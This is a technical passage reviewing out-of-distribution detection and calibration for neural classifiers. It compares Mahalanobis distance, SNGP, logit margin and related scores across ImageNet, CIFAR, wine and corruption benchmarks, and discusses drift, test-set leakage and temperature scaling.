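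Such a score does not guard against inputs far from the training data, because an input 50 units from both groups scores zero, the same as one 0.5 units from both. The method also needs mistakes to learn from, and a network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes hardly any on that data.

Heng and Soh add a second signal, the *logit margin*, the gap between the two highest logits. They weight the two parts so that neither dominates. The table shows how far each score falls short of ranking every right answer above every wrong one, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is about as good as chance. The first two columns give averages over ImageNet and three shifted versions of it, for an image classifier called EVA and for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

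| Score | EVA, ImageNet versions | CLIP, ImageNet versions | CLIP, drawings and other renditions | Product reviews by new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.264 | 0.479 | 0.344 | 0.401 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.284 | 0.619 | 0.608 | 0.750 |
| Logit margin | 0.172 | 0.239 | 0.122 | 0.410 |
| Mahalanobis, correct against wrong | 0.180 | 0.263 | 0.380 | 0.422 |
| Correct against wrong, plus margin | 0.157 | 0.193 | 0.175 | 0.401 |

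Comparing the two groups greatly improved the Mahalanobis distance, and adding the margin helped further on the ImageNet versions. The margin alone, which needs no stored features, gave much of the gain over softmax confidence. On renditions, the combination was worse than the margin. On reviews, it only matched softmax confidence, although pairing the distance with confidence instead of the margin lowered the figure to 0.387. An engineer should therefore compare any combination with its best single part on held-out data. Combining scores also does not answer the more basic objection that neither confidence nor distance measures whether an input belongs to a new class.

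Adding more distances of the same kind can even hurt. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, refused photos with too few training neighbours, measuring distance in the features of six image models. They tuned the distance limit and number of neighbours on one part of ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes as ImageNet, and tested on the rest. With one classifier, distance in the best image model's features achieved 45% of the largest possible accuracy gain, averaged over coverage levels, while a combination of all six achieved 36%. Distance can help avoid mistakes even when it barely detects a change of source. The same distance barely separated ImageNet-V2 from ImageNet, with an OOD AUROC of 0.587 and an FPR95 of 90% (a useless score has 95%).

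### When the cut-off goes stale

All of these cut-offs depend on future ordinary inputs resembling the held-out ones. If a new camera increases the distances of ordinary photos by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate in the bell-curve example rises from 5% to 12.6%. The number of false alarms goes from 495 to about 1,250, and only 6% of alarms are correct.

In Graf and colleagues' liver slides, the false-alarm rate differed between the validation and test sets because healthy liver cells store varying amounts of glycogen, a form of sugar, and cells with little of it look darker and denser. In one drug study, the system flagged some healthy, glycogen-poor tissue as unknown. The distance correctly marked this tissue as unusual, since most of the training tissue was rich in glycogen, but a pathologist doesn't need an alarm for it.

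The most obvious sign of a change is the number of alarms. In the base-rate example, 10,000 inputs should produce about 575. Chance can move that count by about 25 in either direction, and the random choice of the 999 held-out photos can move it by about 70 more. A count of 1,300 is a clear sign of change, but someone has to look at a sample of the flagged inputs to tell whether the cause is a new camera or an influx of aeroplanes. A count of 200 is also a warning, because the cut-off has probably become too loose.

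Fisher's test, a common way to test a whole batch for drift, adds up the logarithms of the p-values and assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculated that with large samples and a batch three times the size of the held-out set, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%. They give a corrected version of the test.

Recomputing the cut-off on fresh held-out data corrects it, but a person has to check the data first. If the new held-out set includes aeroplanes, the cut-off moves outwards and the guard lets more of them pass. Xue and colleagues suggest retraining when high-uncertainty predictions keep recurring. Retraining changes the features, so the engineer then has to recompute the class averages, the covariance matrix and every cut-off.

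## Testing on unfamiliar classes

A cut-off can detect unfamiliar classes only if their inputs score further out than ordinary ones. The claim that distance awareness helps with this comes largely from Liu and colleagues' 2022 tests of SNGP.

### SNGP's original results

Liu and colleagues trained each network ten times from different random starts and averaged the OOD AUROC. They trained a 28-layer wide residual network on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then tested it on images of house numbers, which are clearly different, and on the other CIFAR dataset, which is similar. They also trained BERT to sort chatbot requests into 150 services and tested it on 1,500 requests that belonged to none of them. Finally, they trained a smaller network to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA and added 60 classes that scientists had discovered later to the test.

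| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary network | Spectral normalisation only | GP layer only | SNGP | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
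| Chatbot requests | Out-of-scope requests | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| Bacterial DNA | Unknown bacteria | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.671 |

On photos, nearly all of the improvement came from the GP layer. Spectral normalisation alone changed none of the four image results by more than 0.002. Adding it to the GP layer made a visible difference only for the CIFAR-100 network on house numbers, and that 0.011 gain is smaller than the spread of about 0.02 between training runs. Even the full method gained little on similar classes, where the rise from 0.795 to 0.798 means three more correctly ranked pairs in every thousand. The ensemble did better in both tests on similar classes.

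On text and DNA, the gains from spectral normalisation and the GP layer roughly add up. For chatbot requests, spectral normalisation alone gained 0.025, the GP layer alone 0.044, and both together 0.072. For bacterial DNA, the gains were 0.018, 0.014 and 0.032. One possible reason photos differ is that image networks use batch normalisation, which can undo spectral normalisation's cap on the weights, while BERT doesn't use it.

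If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the false-alarm rate is 5%, these figures imply that SNGP would raise the share of out-of-scope chatbot requests caught from 56% to 84%, but the share of unknown bacteria caught only from 13% to 16%. That would give little protection with real samples, in which unknown classes can make up 60% to 80% of the sequences.

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of network. The image results use the highest softmax probability, which for SNGP already includes the variance. Liu and colleagues also tried the Dempster–Shafer score, which depends on the size of the logits $z_k$ and not only on the differences between them:

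$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)}}$$

Suppose a ten-class network gives an ambiguous pet photo logits of 4 for both cat and dog and 0 for everything else. Its confidence is 0.47. A photo from an unfamiliar class, with one logit of 2 and nine of 0, gets nearly the same confidence, 0.45. The Dempster–Shafer scores of the two photos are much further apart, at 0.08 and 0.38. In a test of CIFAR-10 against house numbers, this score raised the AUROC from 0.960 to 0.984, a larger gain than SNGP had made over the ordinary network.

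Improving the training images can also help more than improving the output layer. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training photo, raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's AUROC on CIFAR-100 photos from 0.893 to 0.923. SNGP reached 0.902 without AugMix and 0.925 with it. Liu and colleagues see AugMix as another way to teach a network which differences matter. It is probably the first thing to try for detecting photos of unfamiliar classes that resemble the training classes, though it barely raised the CIFAR-100 network's AUROC on CIFAR-10 photos (0.795 to 0.798).

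### Current rankings

Most large comparisons since then have tested scores that are applied to already trained networks. They therefore provide a lot of evidence about distance-based scores but little about SNGP, which needs its own training run.

The usual reference is OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), a public leaderboard of about 40 methods. Version 1.5 went online in June 2023, and researchers still test new scores on it. Everyone uses the same trained networks, an 18-layer residual network for the smaller problems and a 50-layer one for full ImageNet (*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, 2026). The near-OOD photos for CIFAR-10 come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and those for ImageNet come from NINCO and SSB-hard, a set of classes chosen to resemble ImageNet's. The far-OOD sets for ImageNet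 are nature photos, textures and the general collection OpenImage-O (*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026).

On these residual networks, the plain Mahalanobis distance does badly. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that on the ImageNet-style sets, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.833 on near photos and 0.901 on far ones, compared with 0.619 and 0.747 for the Mahalanobis distance. Taken alone, these results would suggest that distance-based detection is not worth pursuing.

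The order reverses with larger, pretrained networks and features scaled to unit length. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 scores on eight ImageNet classifiers. Its table for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight, gives the best score for each set of foreign photos. FPR95 is again the share of foreign photos that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones.

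| Foreign photos | Score with the best AUROC | Best AUROC | Best FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | ViM | 0.998 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Mahalanobis++ | 0.988 | 5.8% |
| NINCO | Mahalanobis++ | 0.967 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | NECO | 0.962 | 18.8% |
| SSB-hard | ViM | 0.927 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Relative Mahalanobis++ | 0.842 | 65.0% |

ViM combines the logits with the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data. NECO measures how much of a feature vector's length lies inside those directions. Both use the geometry of the training features, so the top methods in this table are all distance scores in a broad sense. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best method for each set after seeing the results.

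The last row shows a new and much harder test. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos contain labelling mistakes, and some of them show things that are in none of the thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, but was labelled "electric ray". Rozumnyi and colleagues had people check 2,597 doubtful photos using reverse image search and a language model's descriptions, and kept the 655 that clearly showed something outside the thousand classes. These photos come from the same source as the ordinary ones, so a detector can't use a difference in camera or style. They are also hard because someone had already mistaken each one for a member of a known class. Mahalanobis-type scores had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight networks, but even the best combination of score and network, which used the largest network, accepted 64.4% of these photos as familiar.

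The ranking of scores also depends on the kind of data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a medical benchmark, OpenMIBOOD, that covers 14 datasets and 24 scores. Feature-based scores did better than probability-based ones in most of its tests, while some scores that ranked highest on natural photos were unreliable.

### Red wine and white wine

A high AUROC does not show why a score works. In August 2026 Wizgall and colleagues published a small experiment that separates distance from the other ways an input can be unfamiliar. They trained models on white wines, each described by eleven chemical measurements such as acidity and sulfur dioxide. The models predicted a number rather than a class. As in the tests of spectral normalisation, the target numbers came from a known random process, so the researchers could compute how uncertain an ideal learner would be about each wine.

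They then tested whether each model's epistemic uncertainty was higher on 1,500 red wines than on 1,500 white wines held out of training. Red wines as a group lie far from white ones, so this test was easy. For a harder version, they measured each test wine's Mahalanobis distance to the white training wines, sorted the wines into 20 distance bins, and kept equal numbers of reds and whites in each bin. This left about 134 of each colour, the reds nearest to the training data and the whites furthest from its centre.

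| Signal | All wines | Wines matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| SNGP with input-dependent noise | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Gaussian process without a network | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Ideal learner's uncertainty | 0.986 | 0.643 |
| Classifier trained on red against white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The matching forces the Mahalanobis distance's score down to near 0.5, so the interesting result is that SNGP's score fell too. SNGP's uncertainty carried almost no information about red wine beyond distance, and was slightly lower on the matched reds than on the whites. The ensemble's members disagreed more on the reds, whose measurements combine in ways that are rare among whites. For example, the reds have much less sulfur dioxide, along with higher pH and more acid.

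The ideal learner's figure comes from the runs in which a Gaussian process generated the numbers, and the ensemble scored 0.645 on those runs. The ensemble therefore did about as well as a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would. Both fell far short of the classifier that had seen red wine, because being unsure of a wine's number is different from recognising that the wine is red.

Among wines at the same distance, however, SNGP's estimates followed the ideal learner's uncertainty much more closely than the ensemble's did, with a rank correlation of 0.76 against 0.37. The red wines happened to expose the part of that uncertainty that SNGP missed. Wizgall and colleagues warn that this is one shift in one dataset with few matched points, and the 95% interval for SNGP's matched score runs from 0.507 to 0.585. The red wines are still a clear example of a foreign group that a distance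 guard would let through.

The experiment also supports keeping epistemic uncertainty separate from a model's estimate of irreducible noise. When the researchers added the two together, most of the neural networks separated the colours less well. The score of one of the best on all wines, a spectrally normalised network with a Gaussian over its last-layer weights, fell from 0.982 to 0.735.

### The objection that both signals answer the wrong question

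The matched wines fit an objection that Li and colleagues raised in 2025. The operator wants to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, and neither a distance score nor a softmax score measures that. The scores often give the right answer anyway, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that they will. Li and colleagues conclude that using a supervised classifier to detect new classes is fundamentally flawed, and that a better score won't fix it.

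One argument against distance is that a network's features may not contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar classes. In one experiment, an 18-layer residual network was trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When it was shown dogs, the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them largely the same features.

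To see how common this is, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they called an *oracle*, on the features of both ImageNet photos and one foreign set, then tested it on other photos from both. A real detector can't be trained on the foreign set in advance. Even the oracle made mistakes on hard sets such as ImageNet-OOD, which contains photos of classes outside ImageNet. Li and colleagues treat its shortfall as an error that no feature-based score can remove. With the largest version of DINOv2, the shortfall was still more than five percentage points.

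Distance scores also stayed well below the oracle, because they include many directions that don't matter for the foreign set. To measure this, Li and colleagues computed the main directions of the ordinary and foreign features together and kept the number of directions that gave the best Mahalanobis AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best number depended on the foreign set. For a small vision transformer, keeping the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and nature photos worse.

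The researchers give a one-dimensional example in which ordinary inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign inputs follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the ordinary inputs flags values far from 0 on either side and gets an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model that places the ordinary inputs far to the left flags values to the right and gets 0.921. Knowing the exact distribution of ordinary inputs is therefore not enough to choose the best detector. Detection using the features of a 50-layer residual network also improved steadily as the researchers made the fitted Gaussians a worse description of the training data.

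Uncertainty scores have the same problem with missing features, because the logits are computed from the features. They have two other problems. The first is that familiar inputs can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photos show several objects, and human annotators accept more than one label for them. Networks are rightly less sure about these photos. But when Li and colleagues tried to separate them from ImageNet-OOD by uncertainty, the AUROC was only about 0.6, so a detector set to catch the ImageNet-OOD photos would also flag many ordinary ones.

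Foreign inputs can also look certain. Photos of striped textures got the same range of uncertainty as ordinary ImageNet photos, and every uncertainty score detected them at about chance level. Across 14 networks, the common softmax and logit scores let more than 60% of foreign photos pass at the usual threshold. A language model, BART, showed the same weakness after training to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on its own task, but more than 95% of the sentence pairs from a second collection, SNLI, passed as ordinary. (SNLI is a questionable example of failure, because it has the same three labels as the training task. An operator might be glad that those inputs passed.)

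Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty doesn't avoid these problems, because it measures uncertainty about the network's weights. That uncertainty disappears with unlimited data from the known classes, but inputs from unfamiliar classes can still appear. They tested this by putting a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights in a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and detection of unfamiliar classes got worse, approaching that of a network with fixed weights.

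Two simpler fixes also had limited success. Adding the normalised Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence helped some networks detect textures, but gave no clear advantage on nature photos or ImageNet-OOD. The second fix gave a classifier for keyboards and porcupines an extra class for "anything else", trained on cups and skyscrapers. The classifier detected bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but failed to detect hamsters and mice.

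### How far the replies go

In the one-dimensional example, the operator may not know where the foreign inputs will come from. If they centre on −2 instead of 2, the wrong model, which flags only inputs to the right, has an AUROC of 0.079, far worse than chance, while the correct model still gets 0.855. Distance is rarely the best score for a particular foreign set, but it is a reasonable hedge when the set is unknown, which is the worst-case reasoning behind SNGP. Liu and colleagues make a weaker version of this point. They recommend distance from the decision boundary for ambiguous inputs from the usual source, and distance from the training data where a shift is likely and mistakes are serious. They also suggest combining the two in some cases.

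The argument about unlimited data applies to SNGP, whose uncertainty shrank in the million-point test described earlier. It doesn't apply to an exact Gaussian process, as long as the features keep cats and aeroplanes apart. But features don't always keep classes apart, as the 0.537 result for dogs shows.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, give the most useful evidence about the oracle. They fitted detectors to foreign photos in two ways. In the usual way, the detector sees half of a foreign set and is scored on the other half, much like the oracle. In the stricter way, it sees only other foreign sets and is scored on one that is entirely new to it. Their baseline needs no foreign photos at all. It uses the distances $d_c$ to the class averages that Mahalanobis++ computes, and divides the smallest by their variance across classes:

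$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \mathrm{Var}_c\big[d_c(x)\big]$$

This is a relative of MahaVar without its tuning constant. The table shows the average AUROC over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 ones.

| Detector | ImageNet, foreign set seen | ImageNet, foreign set new | CIFAR-100, foreign set seen | CIFAR-100, foreign set new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting to foreign photos | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
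| Linear rule on all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The fitted rule mostly learned to recognise a particular collection. On CIFAR-100, it did worse on a new collection than a score fitted without any foreign photos. This supports Li and colleagues' claim that the best directions don't transfer. It also means the gap between a distance score and the oracle overstates what any practical detector could gain, because most of the oracle's lead is specific to one foreign set. The oracle's failures are more reliable evidence than its successes. They don't seem to result only from its linear form, because in Lee and Kang's ImageNet tests a small neural network with the same inputs reached 0.991 on a set it had been trained on, hardly more than the linear rule.

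They traced the effect to whether the detector can tell which known class an input is near. If a foreign collection consists of flowers, its photos land near the class "daisy", and a fitted rule can learn that inputs near "daisy" are likely to be foreign. That rule works on the flower collection but is useless or harmful on photos of machinery. Rules given only summaries of the distances, without the class names, lost much less performance on new collections. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation set caused no loss, so MahaVar's $\alpha$ can be tuned that way. Any more flexible rule needs to be tested on a whole collection that was not used to fit it.

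The three-class network is an extreme case. A classifier with a thousand classes has to learn many more differences, and one with broad pretraining has to learn even more, which is why EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ reaches 0.967 on NINCO. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining over many classes helps, but argue that it doesn't solve the whole problem. The 65% of photos that pass on Fi-ImageNet-1k suggest that the remaining problem is large when the foreign class closely resembles a known one.

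A model with other knowledge can sometimes detect that remainder. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which compare a photo with written names. The detector gets the names of the thousand known classes plus a list of other names, and flags a photo that matches the other names better. When a language model supplied 20 close relatives of each known class for the list, the average FPR95 over eight vision-language models fell from 77.8% to 58.6%. With the true names of the 522 foreign classes on the list, it fell to 13.8%. Nobody has those names in advance, but the result shows that the photos' features often contain enough information to tell foreign classes from known ones. In a sense it confirms the objection, since the improvement comes from asking more directly whether some other name fits better.

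Wizgall and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion. They accept that good epistemic uncertainty need not detect foreign inputs, and treat the two as separate goals that need separate tests. A distance score isn't guaranteed to detect a new class, but it often does, and an engineer can check by testing it on foreign inputs like those the system might actually receive. A test on house numbers gives little evidence of whether the score would detect a fox.

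### A trained class among the unfamiliar ones

These tests can mislead if the network has already trained on the supposedly unfamiliar class. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents from the Tobacco collection and got an AUROC of 0.326, which means the detector generally ranked the foreign documents as more familiar than the ordinary ones. The ranking was correct because the supposedly foreign documents were memos, which the network had trained on. Memos were also among the documents that defined what the detector treated as ordinary.

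The detector randomly switches off parts of a transformer and measures how much the document's features change. The mistake affected both this detector and plain distance scores. Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data, trained new networks from five random starts, and tested again on the same class.

| Score | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that switches off parts of the network | 0.326 | 0.911 |
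| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Classifier trained to recognise memos | 1.000 | 0.985 |

In the corrected test, plain Mahalanobis distance beat the detector the study set out to examine. The uncorrected test required flagging documents that the distance had correctly scored as familiar, so a reader could easily have wrongly concluded that distance fails on similar documents.

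The last row suggests a way to spot the mistake without retraining. A network that has trained on a class usually separates it perfectly from the others, so a simple supervised classifier on its features scores close to 1, while detectors fitted only to the ordinary data score badly. A class that is both new and difficult tends to be harder for the supervised classifier too. Balachandran flagged a test when the classifier was nearly perfect and the best unsupervised AUROC was below 0.65. This rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests.

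He then checked 24 standard pairs of datasets. The rule flagged one, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is hard because the classes are very similar, not because of a leak. So the finding doesn't undermine the standard leaderboards. The danger is in tests that people assemble themselves, especially when they pick a class that resembles the others as a hard case and forget to remove it from the training data.

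Published test sets have had a different kind of contamination. Some older sets of foreign photos for ImageNet contained photos of ImageNet classes, and according to the work that produced NINCO, these made up more than half of the images in some sets. A detector loses points for correctly accepting such a photo. When Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled cleaned samples from 11 of these sets, EVA02-L's best FPR95 was 12.2%, while on the full sets it ranged from 1.2% to 48.2%. When assembling a trial set, it helps to look through the foreign photos that the detector accepts most readily, because any stray photos of familiar classes will collect there.

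## Testing on corrupted inputs

Fog, a shaky hand or a cheap camera can make photos of known classes look unlike the training data. These photos need a different test from photos of new classes, because the network may still label them correctly, and flagging a correctly labeled photo does harm.

### The corruption benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. They applied 15 artificial corruptions, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and pixelation, to the test photos at five severities each, so every photo has 75 corrupted versions with the same label. Researchers usually train the networks on clean photos only and report averages over corruptions and severities.

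An engineer might want a classifier to flag corrupted photos, or to label them correctly with suitably lower confidence. Suppose a network labels 958 of 1,000 clean photos correctly but only 790 of 1,000 corrupted ones. Flagging every corrupted photo would avoid 210 mistakes but discard 790 correct answers. If the network answers instead, its confidence on the corrupted photos should average about 0.79 and be lowest on the ones it gets wrong, so that a person can check just those.

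Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag corrupted inputs. *COOkeD* (2025) counts shifted photos of known classes as in-distribution, since the classifier should be able to label them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that some shifts make the model's predictions untrustworthy. If an ink mark hides most of a mole, for example, the prediction should be discarded. The paper focuses on medical imaging, where privacy rules and the way hospitals acquire images make it impractical to collect examples of every artefact. It describes a continuum from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and acknowledges that there is no agreed boundary between them.

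A third position, *failure detection*, avoids drawing that boundary. As in the opening section, the goal is to accept correct answers and reject everything else, so a detector isn't penalized for rejecting a foggy photo that the network gets wrong. Both *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) and *TrustLoRA* (2025) describe this goal.

### Why pixel distance misleads

A CIFAR photo has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Adding 0.1 to every value moves the photo by

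$$\sqrt{3072 \times 0.1^2} \approx 5.5$$

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel of a photo by 0.1 moves the photo about as far from the original as adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, because the squared changes average 0.01 in both cases, ignoring values that hit the limits of the range. The brightened photo looks nearly normal, and networks usually still classify it well. The noise obscures edges and fine texture, and it is typically among the corruptions that reduce a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy the most. A score based only on pixel distance from the original cannot tell these two photos apart.

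Large pixel distances are just as hard to interpret. Two unrelated photos whose pixel values typically differ by 0.3 are about 16.6 apart. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to a photo of a cat therefore moves it as far from the original as replacing it with a photo of an aeroplane might.

The distance preservation that keeps the network from confusing cats with aeroplanes also prevents it from ignoring harmless noise. With the lower bound of 0.28 from the earlier example, a noisy image of a cat must be at least 1.55 from the clean original in feature space. A network that is robust to noise would put the two in nearly the same place.

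Liu and colleagues discuss this problem and prove that preserving pixel distance still preserves meaningful distance to some extent. The bounds loosen as pixel distance distorts meaningful distance more. Suppose the noisy cat differs from the clean one by only 0.1 on a scale of meaning, but by 5.5 in pixel distance. If the upper bound is 3.1 times the pixel distance, the features may lie up to 17 apart, about 170 times the meaningful distance, so the guarantee still holds but no longer limits much.

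Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its photos, may do better than spectral normalisation near the training data. Spectral normalisation applies to every input but preserves only a crude distance. Augmentation covers only inputs near the training photos, but it directly teaches the network which changes to ignore there.

### SNGP's results, part by part

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP's two parts separately on all three benchmarks, using a 28-layer wide residual network for the CIFAR sets and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. The table shows calibration error on corrupted photos, averaged over ten training runs.

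| Version | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.153 | 0.258 | 0.103 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.150 | 0.268 | 0.074 |
| GP layer only | 0.100 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| SNGP | 0.099 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.099 | 0.136 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 0.092 | 0.146 | 0.047 |
| Ensemble of ten SNGP networks | 0.042 | 0.064 | 0.050 |

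SNGP was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on corrupted images. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 79.3% on CIFAR-10-C, a change smaller than the spread between training runs, from 55.0% to 55.3% on CIFAR-100-C, and from 40.5% to 41.1% on ImageNet-C. However, SNGP was less confident when it made mistakes. The ensemble of ordinary networks raised accuracy more, to 80.4%, 57.6% and 44.9% respectively.

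If a network is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its calibration error, so these figures give an estimate of how far confidence fell. The ordinary CIFAR-100 network's estimated confidence fell 10 points, from 0.91 on clean photos to 0.81 on corrupted ones, while its accuracy fell 25 points. SNGP's estimated confidence fell 22 points, from 0.83 to 0.61. On CIFAR-10, confidence fell by about 4 points for the ordinary network and about 8 for SNGP, while accuracy fell by about 17. SNGP's confidence therefore responds more to corruption, though on CIFAR-10 it still falls only about half as far as accuracy.

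Nearly all of SNGP's improvement in calibration on corrupted images came from the GP layer. On the CIFAR sets, spectral normalisation alone made no useful difference, and adding it to the GP layer changed the calibration error by 0.001. On ImageNet-C, spectral normalisation alone lowered the error from 0.103 to 0.074, but on clean ImageNet photos it raised the error from 0.032 to 0.079. It probably lowered confidence on all photos, which helps where the network is overconfident and hurts elsewhere. SNGP lowered the error on clean photos too, from 0.032 to 0.013.

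It isn't clear how much of the GP layer's benefit comes from distance awareness. Liu and colleagues also trained a version that used the GP layer with DUQ's gradient penalty instead of spectral normalisation. Its calibration error was 0.149 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.269 on CIFAR-100-C, about the same as an ordinary network's. Adding a GP layer doesn't guarantee better calibration, so an engineer should measure calibration on the finished model.

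Methods that each lower confidence can lower it too much when combined. Adding Monte Carlo dropout to SNGP reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-10-C from 0.099 to 0.055, but it raised the error on CIFAR-100-C from 0.060 to 0.116 and on clean CIFAR-100 photos from 0.030 to 0.128. The rise on clean photos suggests that the combined model was too unsure.

### Training on altered photos

AugMix changes accuracy far more than SNGP does.

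| Training | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C calibration error | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 79.0% | 0.153 | 55.0% | 0.258 |
| SNGP | 79.3% | 0.099 | 55.3% | 0.060 |
| AugMix | 87.5% | 0.035 | 66.4% | 0.131 |
| AugMix and SNGP | 87.1% | 0.026 | 66.4% | 0.064 |

On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix removed about 40% of the ordinary network's mistakes and left it better calibrated than SNGP. On CIFAR-100-C, AugMix was more accurate and SNGP was better calibrated, and combining them kept both advantages. Combining AugMix with the GP layer alone, without spectral normalisation, did almost as well, with calibration errors of 0.028 and 0.066.

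AugMix is therefore a good first step for an engineer who can retrain an image classifier, and a GP layer is worth considering next. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the corruptions in these benchmarks resemble the alterations AugMix uses in training. AugMix may help much less with faults unlike those alterations. SNGP is more attractive for data such as bacterial DNA, for which nobody has a good library of harmless alterations.

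### Lower confidence without distance preservation

*A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (Tian, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) traces overconfidence on shifted photos to the length of the feature vector. Apart from a fixed offset, a class's logit is the product of the length of the class's weight vector, the length of the feature vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The angles mostly determine which class is predicted, and the length of the feature vector scales the confidence. Once a network labels most training photos correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by lengthening every feature vector. The length then becomes large for all photos and hardly varies with how difficult or damaged a photo is.

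Their remedy splits the length into a part $r$ that varies between photos and a constant $\beta$ that all photos share. The network learns both during training. Afterwards, the researchers choose a smaller constant $\beta'$ using ordinary validation photos, and they use the following length instead:

$$r + \beta'\,(1 - e^{-cr})$$

(The full formula also divides by a second learned constant, taken as 1 here.) The last factor is close to 1 for photos with a large $r$ and shrinks the constant further for photos with a small $r$. Suppose a clean photo has $r = 10$, a foggy one has $r = 3$, and the logit gap between the top two classes is 0.2 times the length. With $\beta = 20$ from training, the clean and foggy photos have lengths of 30 and 23 and confidences of 0.998 and 0.990. With $\beta' = 4$ and $c = 0.3$, their lengths are 13.8 and 5.4, and their confidences are 0.94 and 0.75.

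On CIFAR-10-C this method reached a calibration error of 0.067, compared with 0.090 for SNGP and 0.153 for an ordinary network. Tian and colleagues took the last two figures from the 2020 SNGP paper, which used slightly different results from the 2022 one. Accuracy was about the same as SNGP's, at 74.9% and 74.6%. The method puts no constraint on distances inside the network, so good calibration on corrupted photos doesn't depend on preserving them. (Anyone implementing it should check the constant $c$. The text asks for $e^{-cr}$ to equal 0.1 for a photo one standard deviation below the average length, but the printed formula makes it 0.9.)

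An engineer with a finished model can get lower confidence more simply still. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, use temperature scaling. Their method works in four steps:

1. Take labelled photos that the network hasn't trained on and corrupt them in one known way, at several intensities.
2. Find the best temperature for each intensity.
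3. When a batch of new photos arrives, compute the network's average confidence on it, which requires no labels.
4. Use the temperature from the intensity whose average confidence is closest.

The corruption in the first step need not match the one in the new batch. In one example, the new photos had an elastic distortion and the labelled ones were pixelated. The calibration error was lowest at the pixelation level whose average confidence was closest to that of the new photos. A simpler version fits one temperature to all the corrupted sets together, and Salvador and colleagues found it just as effective. Both versions need only the network's outputs, and neither changes any predicted label.

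Both also apply one temperature to the whole batch, so in a batch that mixes clean and foggy photos it will be too high for some and too low for others. A distance signal could in principle adjust for each photo separately, which is SNGP's main advantage over this method, though this method takes much less compute.

### Ranking the mistakes

Good calibration doesn't show that a network is more confident about the photos it classifies correctly, since a network that gives every photo the same confidence can have a calibration error of zero. Postels and colleagues therefore used error AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct classifications from incorrect ones.

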